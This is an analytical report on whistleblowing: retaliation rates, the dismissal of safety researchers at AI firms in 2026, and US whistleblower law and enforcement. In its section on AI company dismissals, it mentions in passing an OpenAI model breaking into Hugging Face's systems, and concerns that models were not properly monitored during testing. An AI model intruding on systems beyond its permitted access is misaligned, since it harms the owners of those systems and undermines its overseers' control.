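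In England, hospital staff can take concerns to a Freedom to Speak Up guardian, whose main task is to support and protect the person raising the concern. The concern may be a hazard, such as a faulty monitor, or an accusation against a senior doctor. Guardians should help most with accusations, but *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a mathematical model of whistleblowing in England's health service, gives a reason to doubt that protecting one person is enough.

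The model focuses on the whistleblower's colleagues. Suppose a nurse reports that a ward has been skipping a safety check. If most of the staff skipped it too, supporting the nurse means admitting their own part. In the model, if the violation is not serious enough for outsiders to verify on their own, no colleagues back the whistleblower once they are implicated beyond a certain threshold. This threshold is lower when managers have more power over colleagues' careers. Protecting the nurse's job doesn't change the threshold, because the protection affects only the nurse's decision to speak.

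This last result depends heavily on the assumption that colleagues don't consider the whistleblower's protection when deciding whether to speak. Real colleagues may well watch what happens to the nurse first. The argument is still useful because a hospital could test whether colleagues confirm a report when an investigator asks them. But it is a theory, with no figures on whether guardians have made patients safer.

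### What has the EU's channel duty changed?

The EU directive should eventually provide better evidence, because it created thousands of new channels in a short time. A report listed in EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Roundup of updates May 2025* (2025) found a surge in whistleblowing after the directive, a sign that people are using the channels. In a survey of 2,200 companies in Europe and the US by EQS Group (2025) and a Swiss university, almost half of the companies affected by misconduct said their reporting systems had helped them uncover a large share of the resulting financial losses. These companies were judging their own systems, and their answers concerned financial losses rather than hazards.

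The European Economic and Social Committee's *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026) covers Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania, and is based on meetings with interested groups, written contributions and a questionnaire. These methods can show that a channel is hard to find or that workers don't trust it, but they can't show whether it has reduced injuries.

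Member states passed their laws at different times, some of them years late, so researchers could run a stronger test by checking whether workplace accidents fell sooner in countries that acted sooner. But most of these laws introduced a channel duty and protection from retaliation together, so either might explain a fall in accidents. Comparing firms just above and just below 50 workers would help separate the two effects, because the protection covers workers at firms of any size, while the general channel duty starts at 50 workers. Serious accidents are rare in firms this small, so researchers would need data from a great many of them.

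### From duty to fewer accidents

The first link, whether firms required to have a channel set one up, is the easiest to measure, and the Japanese surveys suggest that most large firms do. But a firm that claims to have a channel may not have one that works. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested company hotlines in the field and found disconnected phone lines, emails that bounced and web links that led to the wrong page. In one case, the person who answered didn't know the number was the whistleblowing hotline.

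Some evidence that channels lead to more reports comes from the reported surge in the EU and the growing willingness to report at two railroad sites. Evidence that reports lead to repairs comes mainly from the railroads, where evaluators could list the changes but often couldn't tell how well the railroad had carried them out. The strongest evidence that repairs reduce accidents is the fall in derailments at a single railroad site with a comparison. All of the railroad evidence comes from a voluntary programme.

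Studies have tested other laws more convincingly than those that require internal channels. US employers can usually fire people for almost any reason, but states have gradually adopted exceptions, including one that forbids firing workers for claiming compensation for an injury. In *Legal Protection against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) compared states that adopted this exception at different times and found that workplaces became safer. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* uses a similar method to study states that restricted agreements keeping employees quiet. Whistleblowers there, who reported to the government rather than to their employer, prompted more safety inspections, and injuries fell at the workplaces that inspectors visited.

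None of these studies tests whether legally requiring an internal channel affects accident rates. They also don't measure accidents after workers used an internal channel to accuse a superior of hiding a danger, as the engineer with the false certificate would have to do.

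## How often are people punished for reporting?

Published estimates of the share of people who suffer retaliation for reporting range from a minority to a large majority. The Ethics and Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US non-profit, surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries for *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023). Of those who had reported misconduct, 46% said they suffered retaliation. In the previous edition, the rate for American companies was 79%. Estimates differ so much mainly because researchers ask different people and count different things as retaliation.

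### One thousand reporters

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people in an industry report wrongdoing in one year. Of these, 950 report only inside their firms, which retaliate against 190 of them (20%). The other 50 also go to a regulator or a newspaper, and firms retaliate against 30 of them (60%).

Most of this retaliation consists of poor reviews, worse shifts or colleagues who stop talking to the person who reported. But 35 people lose their jobs because of their reports, 20 from the internal group and 15 from the external one. Four people win a retaliation case in court. Ten of the external cases become famous, and nine of those involve retaliation, because journalists are more likely to write about an engineer who lost a job than about one whose boss thanked them.

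| Who counts as a reporter | What counts as retaliation | Reporters | Cases of retaliation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who reported | Any harm | 1,000 | 220 | 22% |
| Everyone who reported and still has a job | Any harm | 965 | 185 | 19% |
| Everyone who reported | Dismissal | 1,000 | 35 | 3.5% |
| Everyone who reported | Harm that a court confirmed | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| People who went outside | Any harm | 50 | 30 | 60% |
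| People with famous cases | Any harm | 10 | 9 | 90% |

All six rates describe the same industry in the same year. Someone who collected only the famous cases would find a rate about four times as high as a survey of everybody would. That person might then warn workers that reporting is almost certain to end badly, even though most of the 1,000 people came to no harm.

The measured rate also depends on who decides what counts as retaliation. In surveys, the reporters decide, and they can be wrong in both directions. A poor review they see as retaliation may be deserved, and a manager may block a promotion they never hear about. Courts examine the evidence more carefully, but only for the few people who sue, and some who lose may have suffered retaliation they couldn't prove. A rate based on court victories is therefore a rough minimum.

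### What workforce surveys find

ECI's 2023 survey is the nearest real equivalent to the first two rows of the table. The polling company Ipsos ran it through an online panel between August 2022 and January 2023. In the median country, 65% of employees had seen at least one of 26 kinds of misconduct in the past year, and 72% of those employees had reported it. Of those who reported, 46% suffered retaliation.

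Multiplying medians from different countries is not strictly correct, but it gives a rough idea of the scale. In a firm of 1,000 people, about 650 would see misconduct within about a year, 470 would report it and 215 would believe they had suffered retaliation for reporting. Because that is more than a fifth of the workforce, much of the retaliation is probably mild, and many of the reports probably concern everyday matters. ECI also counts people who suffered retaliation after only some of their reports, such as somebody who made six reports and got into trouble over one.

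On the other hand, ECI surveyed only people who were working at least 20 hours a week for a single employer, so it left out anyone who had lost a job for reporting and hadn't found another. The survey may overstate how often people suffer serious retaliation while also missing some of those who suffered most.

Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) gives a median retaliation rate of 61% for the ten countries it surveyed in 2020. But NAVEX, the hotline company, reports that ECI's later edition puts the 2020 rate at 46%, the same as in 2023. The higher figure comes from a general question about misconduct and the lower one from questions about specific kinds, which probably explains most of the difference.

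This makes it risky to read a trend into ECI's numbers. In the United States, the retaliation rate was 22% in 2013, 44% in the survey behind ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), and 79% in 2020. It is hard to believe that retaliation more than tripled in seven years, though managers may have become more vindictive, and the 2020 survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many workplaces were under strain. ECI has also changed the companies that collect its data, and its methods changed with them.

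In the American figures for 2020, 92% of top managers who reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation, compared with 45% of employees who managed nobody. This is surprising, because senior people have more power to protect themselves. Perhaps they report more serious matters, or accuse people who are equally powerful. But top managers were also more likely to say that they had seen misconduct, felt pressure to break rules and worked in a strong ethical culture, so it may be that some people in online panels tend to answer yes.

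The 79% figure comes mostly from managers' answers. Unless middle managers suffered retaliation more often than top managers, at most 28% of the reporters had no management role. For an ordinary engineer or mechanic, 45% is probably a better estimate of the risk of retaliation than 79%.

Surveys of US federal employees give even lower rates. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' employment appeals, has run such surveys for decades. Typically, a minority of those who reported wrongdoing said they had faced reprisals or threats of reprisal. Federal workers are harder to fire than most private employees, so these results may not carry over to a chemical plant or an AI company.

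### What famous cases show

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) took a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, mostly reading interviews and news reports.

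In a sample of 30 people, 17 (57%) clearly suffered retaliation. Three other cases were unclear, and counting them as retaliation raises the rate to 67%. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 81%, if the sample was representative.

| Outcome in the 30 cases | Share |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
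| Death threats | 13–23% |

The 57–67% rate among famous cases is not far above the 46% in ECI's workforce survey, and it is below ECI's American figure. The gap is smaller than the invented example suggests, probably because the two studies count different harms. An employee can report being snubbed by a supervisor in a questionnaire, but a newspaper article might not mention it. Beri and Baker also preferred to leave a field blank rather than guess.

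The difference is clearer in the kind of harm people suffered. At least six of the 30 people lost their jobs unjustly and four received death threats, including Arnold Gundersen, who blew the whistle on Nuclear Energy Services. If death threats were anywhere near that common among the hundreds of people who report misconduct in a large firm each year, we would probably have heard about it.

Half of the 30 people reported internally first, but at least 25 eventually reported to someone outside, so at least 10 of the 15 who started inside their organisation later went outside it. Beri and Baker include only people whose reports eventually had some effect, and admit that this leaves out failed reports and unreported wrongdoing. A worker whose boss fixed the problem quickly would not appear on a list of notable whistleblowers either. The 30 cases are good evidence of how bad retaliation can get,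 but they can't be used to estimate how often internal reports lead to it.

Other well-known studies have a similar limitation. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied corporate frauds that had already come to light at large American companies. Most of the employees they could name as whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. But the data would not include an employee who stopped a fraud early and quietly, because that fraud would never have become public.

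### Health and later careers

Harm to whistleblowers' health is harder to count than job losses. Beri and Baker cite a study by Kesselheim and colleagues of 26 people who had reported pharmaceutical companies, 13 of whom described stress-related health problems such as panic attacks, insomnia and anxiety. All 26 had filed lawsuits under a US law that pays whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. Years of litigation are stressful in themselves, and the study didn't compare these whistleblowers with similar people who had kept quiet. It therefore can't separate the effects of retaliation from those of going to court or discovering that one's employer is breaking the law.

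Stress may also make people who report less able to protect themselves. Only four of Beri and Baker's 30 people sought anonymity, even though it would have made retaliation harder. This is partly because anonymous sources make less memorable stories and so are less likely to become famous. But Beri and Baker also had the impression that many of the 30 were too distressed to make careful decisions. Two of the four who sought anonymity were later identified.

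Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% of the 30 people, made little or no difference to 23–40% and helped 17–30%. The last group includes Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million after exposing pollution by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. She had never worked for the utility, so it couldn't fire her. An employee in a small industry, where most potential employers know one another, is in a much weaker position. Beri and Baker think this applies to AI, where researchers move in the same social circles and may have very high pay to lose.

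ECI found in earlier research that retaliation usually starts within three weeks of a report and tends to continue for a year or more. A firm that checks on a reporter only once, after a month, would catch the start of the retaliation but miss the rest. Japanese law presumes that a dismissal within a year of a report is retaliation. This covers the most dangerous period, but a manager could avoid the presumption by waiting until the year is over.

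### What makes retaliation more likely?

Workers seem to face the greatest risk of retaliation when they report serious misconduct. The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe studied American whistleblowers and found that retaliation was most certain and severe when the misconduct was part of how the organisation regularly made its money. This makes sense, because a firm can fix a loose handrail cheaply, but its managers may feel threatened by a report that its whole testing programme is false. Unfortunately, reports of serious misconduct are also the ones regulators most need.

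The rank of the accused should matter for a similar reason. A supervisor can give the reporter a poor review, while a plant director can close a department or block the reporter from getting another job in the company. A senior person may also be worth more to the firm than the reporter, which gives colleagues a reason to side with the senior person. ECI's figures can't be used to test this directly, because they are grouped by the reporter's rank.

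People who report outside the firm also tend to suffer more retaliation. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran found this link in a meta-analysis of earlier studies. Managers may be angrier about a call to a regulator than about a call to the company hotline, but the retaliation may also come before the external report. If an engineer reports a false certificate internally, is demoted, and calls the regulator the next day, a survey would record an external reporter who suffered retaliation, even though the external report didn't cause the demotion.

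Seriousness could also explain part of the link, since people are more likely to call a regulator about a serious danger, and serious accusations draw more retaliation whether they are made inside or outside the firm. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the date of each report and each reprisal. Without that information, it would be a mistake to tell workers they will be safe if they report only within the firm. Rothschild and Miethe found no method of reporting that reliably protected people.

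The employer's culture probably matters too. According to ECI, organisations with strong ethics programmes have less misconduct, more reporting and less retaliation. ECI's members run such programmes for a living, and well-managed firms may do better on all three measures for other reasons. Still, the pattern is plausible, because managers are less likely to punish someone for reporting if their own boss would object.

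Differences between countries are harder to interpret, because a low rate of retaliation can mean either that a workplace is safe or that frightened people have stopped reporting. In ECI's 2020 survey, 90% of reporters in India said they suffered retaliation, compared with 41% in Russia. Indians were also the most likely to report the misconduct they saw (97%), and Russians the least likely (64%). If the Russians who expected retaliation kept quiet, those who did report would have had less to fear.

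### Disputed dismissals at AI companies

In 2026, several people who worked on AI safety lost their jobs at OpenAI and xAI in disputed circumstances. There are too few cases to calculate a rate, and they became news because the people involved objected publicly. They show that an employer and a former employee can describe the same dismissal very differently.

In January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. According to Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, this happened within weeks of the executive objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and that it dismissed the executive for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies.

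In June, Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued xAI and SpaceX, alleging that repeated warnings to leaders about Grok, xAI's chatbot, had led to the loss of the job. The concerns included security vulnerabilities, biased answers, misinformation and harmful outputs, according to iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026). Kim was reportedly due to discuss some of them internally shortly before leaving. When the suit became public, xAI had not responded to the allegations in detail, and no court had tested them.

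The largest dispute concerns Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed from its safety team in the autumn. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of how its AI broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager.

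The first reports, on 1 October, said that OpenAI had fired the three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. A week later, the three published a four-page letter. They denied leaking to a news site concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, or doing anything improper in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and said that colleagues had become afraid to speak.

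*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) compares the separate accounts that each of the three also gave. Korbak said the company gave a reason verbally but not in writing, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said the stated reason was accessing an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting work, and the IT department never acted on Wang's later request to remove it.

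*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) cites a letter saying that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and believes that OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI rejects this. In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not publicly specified the violations.

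On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The three say they never gave confidential OpenAI information to anyone outside the company.

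The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wrote that two other employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November, but individual members of Congress can't compel a company to answer.

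### Why motive is so hard to prove

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests asking four questions before a dismissal, and these are useful for comparing the cases here. Two are fairly easy to answer. All five people lost their jobs, which is plainly an adverse action, and by most accounts their employers knew about their safety work or concerns. It is much harder to establish whether the law protected what they did and whether their actions led to the dismissal.

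Legal protection depends on what a report is about and who receives it. Bias and misinformation would probably fall short of a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, though some harmful outputs might qualify. SB 53 also does not name private evaluators such as METR as recipients, so it might not forbid the firing even if OpenAI did fire Korbak for talking to METR. It could protect concerns that any of the three raised with their own managers.

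When someone is dismissed soon after reporting a concern, the timing is often the first evidence of retaliation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that firms in an industry dismiss 6% of their staff each year for ordinary reasons, or 0.5% a month. Of 1,000 people who report a concern, about five would be dismissed within a month even if no firm retaliated. If 20 are dismissed, about 15 of the dismissals are probably retaliation, but the timing looks equally suspicious in all 20, including the five or so in which the employer did nothing wrong. A regulator with figures for the whole industry could therefore be confident that retaliation was happening but unable to tell which dismissals were retaliatory.

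An employer's stated reason can also be both true and a pretext. Many people break some rule in the course of a year, by leaving a document on the wrong drive or keeping access they no longer need. A company that searches the records of everyone who annoys it will therefore find violations, all of which may be real. To judge whether the reason was a pretext, outsiders need to know what happened to other people who did the same thing. OpenAI's account of Wang's case would be more convincing if it had also dismissed a salesperson for keeping access to an executive's inbox, and Wang's would be more convincing if other staff had done this without any penalty. The company holds almost all the records of how it treated other staff, and outsiders usually see them only if a case goes to court.

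Even the disappearing messages are consistent with both accounts. Someone passing on secrets would want to leave no trace, but many security-conscious people use the setting for ordinary conversations, and a worker who feared retaliation would have an extra reason to use it. The setting also destroys evidence that could have cleared the researchers.

Korbak's case is further complicated because the alleged misconduct and the safety work may be the same act. In the usual retaliation case, an engineer reports a danger and the employer gives another reason for the dismissal, such as missed deadlines, so a court can ask which of the two led to it. If Korbak's account of the stated reason is right, there may be only one cause to consider. The question would then be whether Korbak's job included sharing what METR received, which depends on instructions and policies that neither side has published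 in full.

OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish more, including the privacy of the people it dismissed and the risk of a lawsuit. But its remaining staff don't know what happened, and they can't wait for a court to rule on the motive for the dismissals before deciding whether to report problems.

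## Does legal protection help those who report?

An employer's motive is hard to prove, so many US whistleblower laws require the worker to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. Even so, few workers win, and those who get anything usually get it by settling.

### What a worker has to prove

Suppose the engineer with the false certificate works at a nuclear plant and calls its hotline in March. In May the company lays off ten of its 100 engineers, including the one who called. The trial judge in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2024, told the jury that a worker suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had to show that the employer knew about a protected report and that the report was a "contributing factor" in an adverse action. The nuclear law requires workers to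 show much the same things, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's four questions for managers address the same points.

The engineer should be able to show most of this easily. The hotline gave the engineer a case number, the manager has heard about the call, and a layoff is an adverse action. Proof that the report contributed is usually circumstantial, such as the timing of the layoff. But the engineer only has to show that the report probably played some part, even if the main reason was money.

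The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have laid off the engineer anyway. Suppose it says it chose the ten lowest-ranked engineers. If this engineer ranked 95th in January, before the call, the company has a good defence. If the engineer ranked 40th in January and fell to 95th when the manager redid the list in April, the company needs to explain the drop. This standard has no exact percentage, but it requires much more than a slight balance of probability. A juror who thinks the layoff had a 60% chance of happening anyway should probably find for the engineer.

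Congress adopted this test for federal employees in 1989 because the older law had required them to show that their report was a "significant" or "predominant" factor. It later used the test in laws for nuclear power, airlines, railroads and finance. California's SB 53 uses it too. The EU's directive helps workers more by presuming that the harm was retaliation.

An engineer at an ordinary chemical plant may face a harder test. Under the general workplace safety law, a worker has to show that the dismissal would not have happened without the report. Suppose a manager fires the engineer partly for the report and partly for missed deadlines, and nobody can tell whether the deadlines alone would have been enough. The engineer would probably win under the nuclear law but lose under the workplace safety law. The engineer also can't sue the employer under the workplace safety law. If OSHA finds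 retaliation, the Labor Department's lawyers decide whether to go to court, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a note by the law firm Conn Maciel Carey.

### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray wrote research for customers of the bank UBS on securities backed by commercial mortgages, and had to certify that it was independent. In December 2011 and January 2012, Murray told a supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing for research that would help their business. The supervisor was sympathetic but told Murray to write what the business wanted, and soon after recommended cutting Murray's job. UBS dismissed Murray in February 2012, a few months after a very strong performance review. The bank blamed difficult markets and a $2 billion trading loss in London.

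A jury sided with Murray in 2017, but an appeals court threw out the verdict in 2022 because the judge hadn't told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". The same court had already imposed this requirement on railroad workers. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the requirement. The justices took retaliatory intent to mean something like hostility, and held that a worker only has to show that the employer treated them worse because of the report.

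It seems right not to require whistleblowers to prove hostility, because people can retaliate without ill will. Murray's supervisor may have liked Murray and even agreed with the complaint, but still wanted to be rid of an employee who annoyed the trading desk. If the law required proof of hostility, an employer could escape liability in such a case.

Despite that ruling, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit threw out Murray's $903,300 award again in February 2025, for a different reason. The judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the appeals court held that the report must help cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of being sued before it fires a whistleblower. The report has affected how the dismissal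 happens, but may not have made it more likely.

One of the three judges dissented. Murray told the Supreme Court in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that eight other federal appeals courts use the wording the Second Circuit rejected. In November 2025 the justices refused to hear the case, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025). By then Murray had spent more than 13 years on the dispute and had no award. The same provision governs claims in several industries, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), so a mechanic or a train driver may now find it slightly harder to win in New York than in other parts of the country.

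### Digital Realty and the penalty for reporting internally

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers financial whistleblowers more than Sarbanes-Oxley does, including double back pay and the right to go straight to court. In 2018 the Supreme Court limited who can claim these benefits. An employee named Somers had told senior managers at Digital Realty, a property company, about possible securities violations, and lost the job. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018), the court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so it did not cover Somers, who had reported only internally.

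Both the SEC and the Justice Department had wanted the law to cover internal reports (Sidley, *US Supreme Court Narrows Definition of Whistleblower*, 2018). The Supreme Court based its decision on the law's definition of a whistleblower, so only Congress can change the result.

An accountant who is fired after reporting false accounts only to the company's audit committee has no claim under Dodd-Frank, but one who had already sent the same facts to the SEC probably does. Goodwin's *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) warned that employees might therefore skip internal reporting. This is an odd result, because U.S. law requires listed companies to run internal channels for these complaints. Congress had corrected the same mistake for nuclear workers in 1992 by protecting those who report internally.

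The Supreme Court's narrowing of Dodd-Frank did limited damage. Sarbanes-Oxley still protects both internal and external reports, as National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank Act Whistleblower Protections* points out. A well-advised accountant can also report to the SEC and the audit committee on the same day. But most people who find something wrong at work don't consult a lawyer before mentioning it, and they are the ones who lose Dodd-Frank's protection. For safety problems, Dodd-Frank matters only when a company has also misled investors about the danger.

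### How claims end

In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Moberly studied decisions in Sarbanes-Oxley cases from the Act's first three years. Workers won 3.6% of the cases OSHA decided and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative law judge. Many lost on legal points, such as filing too late or working for a company the Act didn't cover, before anyone considered why the employer had fired them. Moberly also thought officials had read the Act too strictly and sometimes misapplied its burden of proof.

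More recent results are no better. The table shows how cases ended in fiscal year 2023, the latest year in a set of OSHA figures broken down by law.

| Law | Cases | OSHA found retaliation | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn or moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General workplace safety | 2,688 | 12 | 675 | 1,550 | 451 |
| Railroads | 177 | 1 | 31 | 110 | 35 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 114 | 2 | 17 | 73 | 22 |
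| Aviation | 66 | 2 | 9 | 43 | 12 |
| Environmental laws | 56 | 2 | 20 | 26 | 8 |
| Nuclear | 16 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| All laws OSHA enforces | 3,649 | 23 | 868 | 2,154 | 604 |

OSHA found retaliation in 0.6% of cases, and another 24% settled. Nuclear workers did little better over a longer period, from 2018 to 2023, when OSHA found retaliation in two of their 159 cases (1.3%) and 43 (27%) settled. Over the same six years, workers won about 1.9% of the Sarbanes-Oxley cases that OSHA decided for either side, roughly half the rate Moberly found.

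These rates leave out people whose complaints never became cases. OSHA received 14,125 complaints in the 2025 financial year but opened only 3,352 cases, according to its budget request for 2027. Many of the other complaints were probably about matters outside OSHA's authority, since the agency has redesigned its complaint form to direct people with such complaints elsewhere.

Employers have good reason to settle when the evidence against them is strong, which leaves OSHA to decide the weaker cases, so the figures don't show that over 99% of the claims were false. But a settlement may be worth very little, and the figures put workers who got their jobs back in the same category as those who accepted a month's pay.

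The law can also help people who never file a claim, by discouraging managers from retaliating, and this may matter more than compensation. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that retaliation would cost the engineer $100,000, and that a quarter of victims recover half their loss. The average loss is still $87,500. With a 30% chance of retaliation, the engineer expects to lose $26,250 by reporting. With no hotline the report is worth only $20,000, so the engineer stays quiet. But if the threat of a lawsuit also cuts the chance of retaliation to 20%, the expected loss falls to $17,500, and the engineer reports. (All these figures are invented.) The number of successful claims is evidence of how often the law compensates people, but it is almost no evidence of how much retaliation the law prevents.

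### Years of waiting

The average OSHA investigation took 150 days in 2010, 238 in 2015 and 279 by March 2020, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2020). Delays were far worse in one western region. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) reports that 88% of investigations there missed their legal deadlines, by an average of 634 days. The audit also found that 72 of the 75 investigations checked had an error in at least one essential step, such as interviewing witnesses.

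Those 75 were not a fair sample of the country. Almost all came from a region with about twice the average caseload, and a former investigator who had complained about the programme picked 15 of them. An audit of three other regions in 2015 had found incomplete work in only 18% of cases. The auditors found no misconduct in the western region, and couldn't tell whether the missing steps would have changed any results.

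The average age of open cases has since fallen, from 187 days in the 2024 financial year to 151 in 2025, after OSHA set up special teams to deal with the oldest ones. (These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2020, because the age of open cases isn't the same as the time it takes to finish one.) But the number of staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. The budget request would move 38 of those posts to a new Office of Civil Rights, along with responsibility for enforcing every retaliation law except the one on general workplace safety. That office, which has no record of handling claims from nuclear, aviation and railroad workers, would then receive them.

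A worker without savings may accept a poor settlement rather than wait nine months for an answer. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, workers can go to federal court if the Labor Department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days, as Murray did, but this only helps those who can find a lawyer. OSHA told Congress that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards, because they fear that any retaliation will take too long to investigate.

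### Do people report more when being fired costs less?

*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used changes in US state unemployment benefits to test how the cost of losing a job affects whistleblowing. These benefits reduce that cost whether or not workers can prove why they lost their jobs. When benefits became more generous, workers made more safety complaints to OSHA.

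In the inequality for the engineer's decision, more generous benefits lower only C, the cost of retaliation. The result therefore suggests that fear of losing income keeps people quiet, and that some speak up when the loss is smaller. It also fits Johnson and colleagues' finding that workplaces became safer in states that stopped firms from firing people for claiming injury compensation.

The complaints went to a regulator, so the study doesn't show whether people would also have used a company hotline more. They might have, since a worker can lose a job over either kind of report. States may also raise benefits when other things are changing, such as the number of jobs available, although comparing states helps with this. Benefits also don't prevent blacklisting or a bad reference, which could matter more to a specialist in a small industry than a few months' income.

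This approach appeals to lawmakers because it pays quickly. A fund that covered part of a dismissed whistleblower's wages while OSHA investigated would help even if the worker eventually lost the case. But some people who expected to be fired anyway would file reports just to collect the money, so the fund would need at least a quick check that each report was reasonable.

### Do rewards draw reports away from firms?

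Rewards give people something to gain from reporting. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues on the government's behalf over fraud can keep a share of the money recovered. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied appeals court rulings that made such lawsuits more or less attractive in different parts of the country. Where the incentives became stronger, people filed more lawsuits, the government spent longer investigating them, and a larger share ended in settlements.

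If rewards had mainly attracted people with bad claims, we would expect the share of cases that settled to fall. It didn't, which is fairly good evidence that rewards bring real fraud to light. It is weaker evidence that they do the same for safety problems, because a near-disaster that costs the government nothing leaves no recovered money to pay a reward from.

Business groups have long worried that rewards encourage people to bypass the company, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose the engineer's firm has a good internal channel, and a report through it is worth $50,000 to the engineer after allowing for possible retaliation. A regulator is slower, so reporting there would be worth only $10,000. A 5% chance of a $2 million award for external reports would add $100,000, making the regulator the better choice at $110,000. The firm might then not learn about the vessel until an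 inspector arrives.

But the result depends on the rules of the scheme. If someone reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the date of the internal report when it considers an award, and using the internal channel can increase the payment. Under rules like these, the engineer can tell the firm first and still have a chance at the $2 million. When the SEC wrote the rules, companies asked it to make internal reporting compulsory, and it refused. Compulsory internal reporting would have given dishonest managers time to destroy evidence.

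Rewards don't seem to have stopped most insiders from reporting internally. The SEC has said in several annual reports that about three-quarters or more of the insiders who won awards had raised their concerns internally first. That figure covers only people whose information led to a large penalty, and we don't know what they would have done without the prospect of money. It also suggests that many people go to the SEC because their firm failed to act. A company worried about losing reports to the SEC has more control over how it handles internal reports than over the size of the awards.

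None of this fully answers the worry for hazardous industries, where a few days' delay can matter far more than in accounting. If a legislature offered rewards for reports about dangerous AI models or chemical plants, it would make sense to pay people who told the firm and the regulator at the same time at least as much as people who told only the regulator.

### Contracts that keep people quiet

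Some workers stay quiet because they signed a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to reveal confidential information, or a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticise the company at all. Non-disparagement agreements are harder to defend, since they apply even when everything the worker says is already public.

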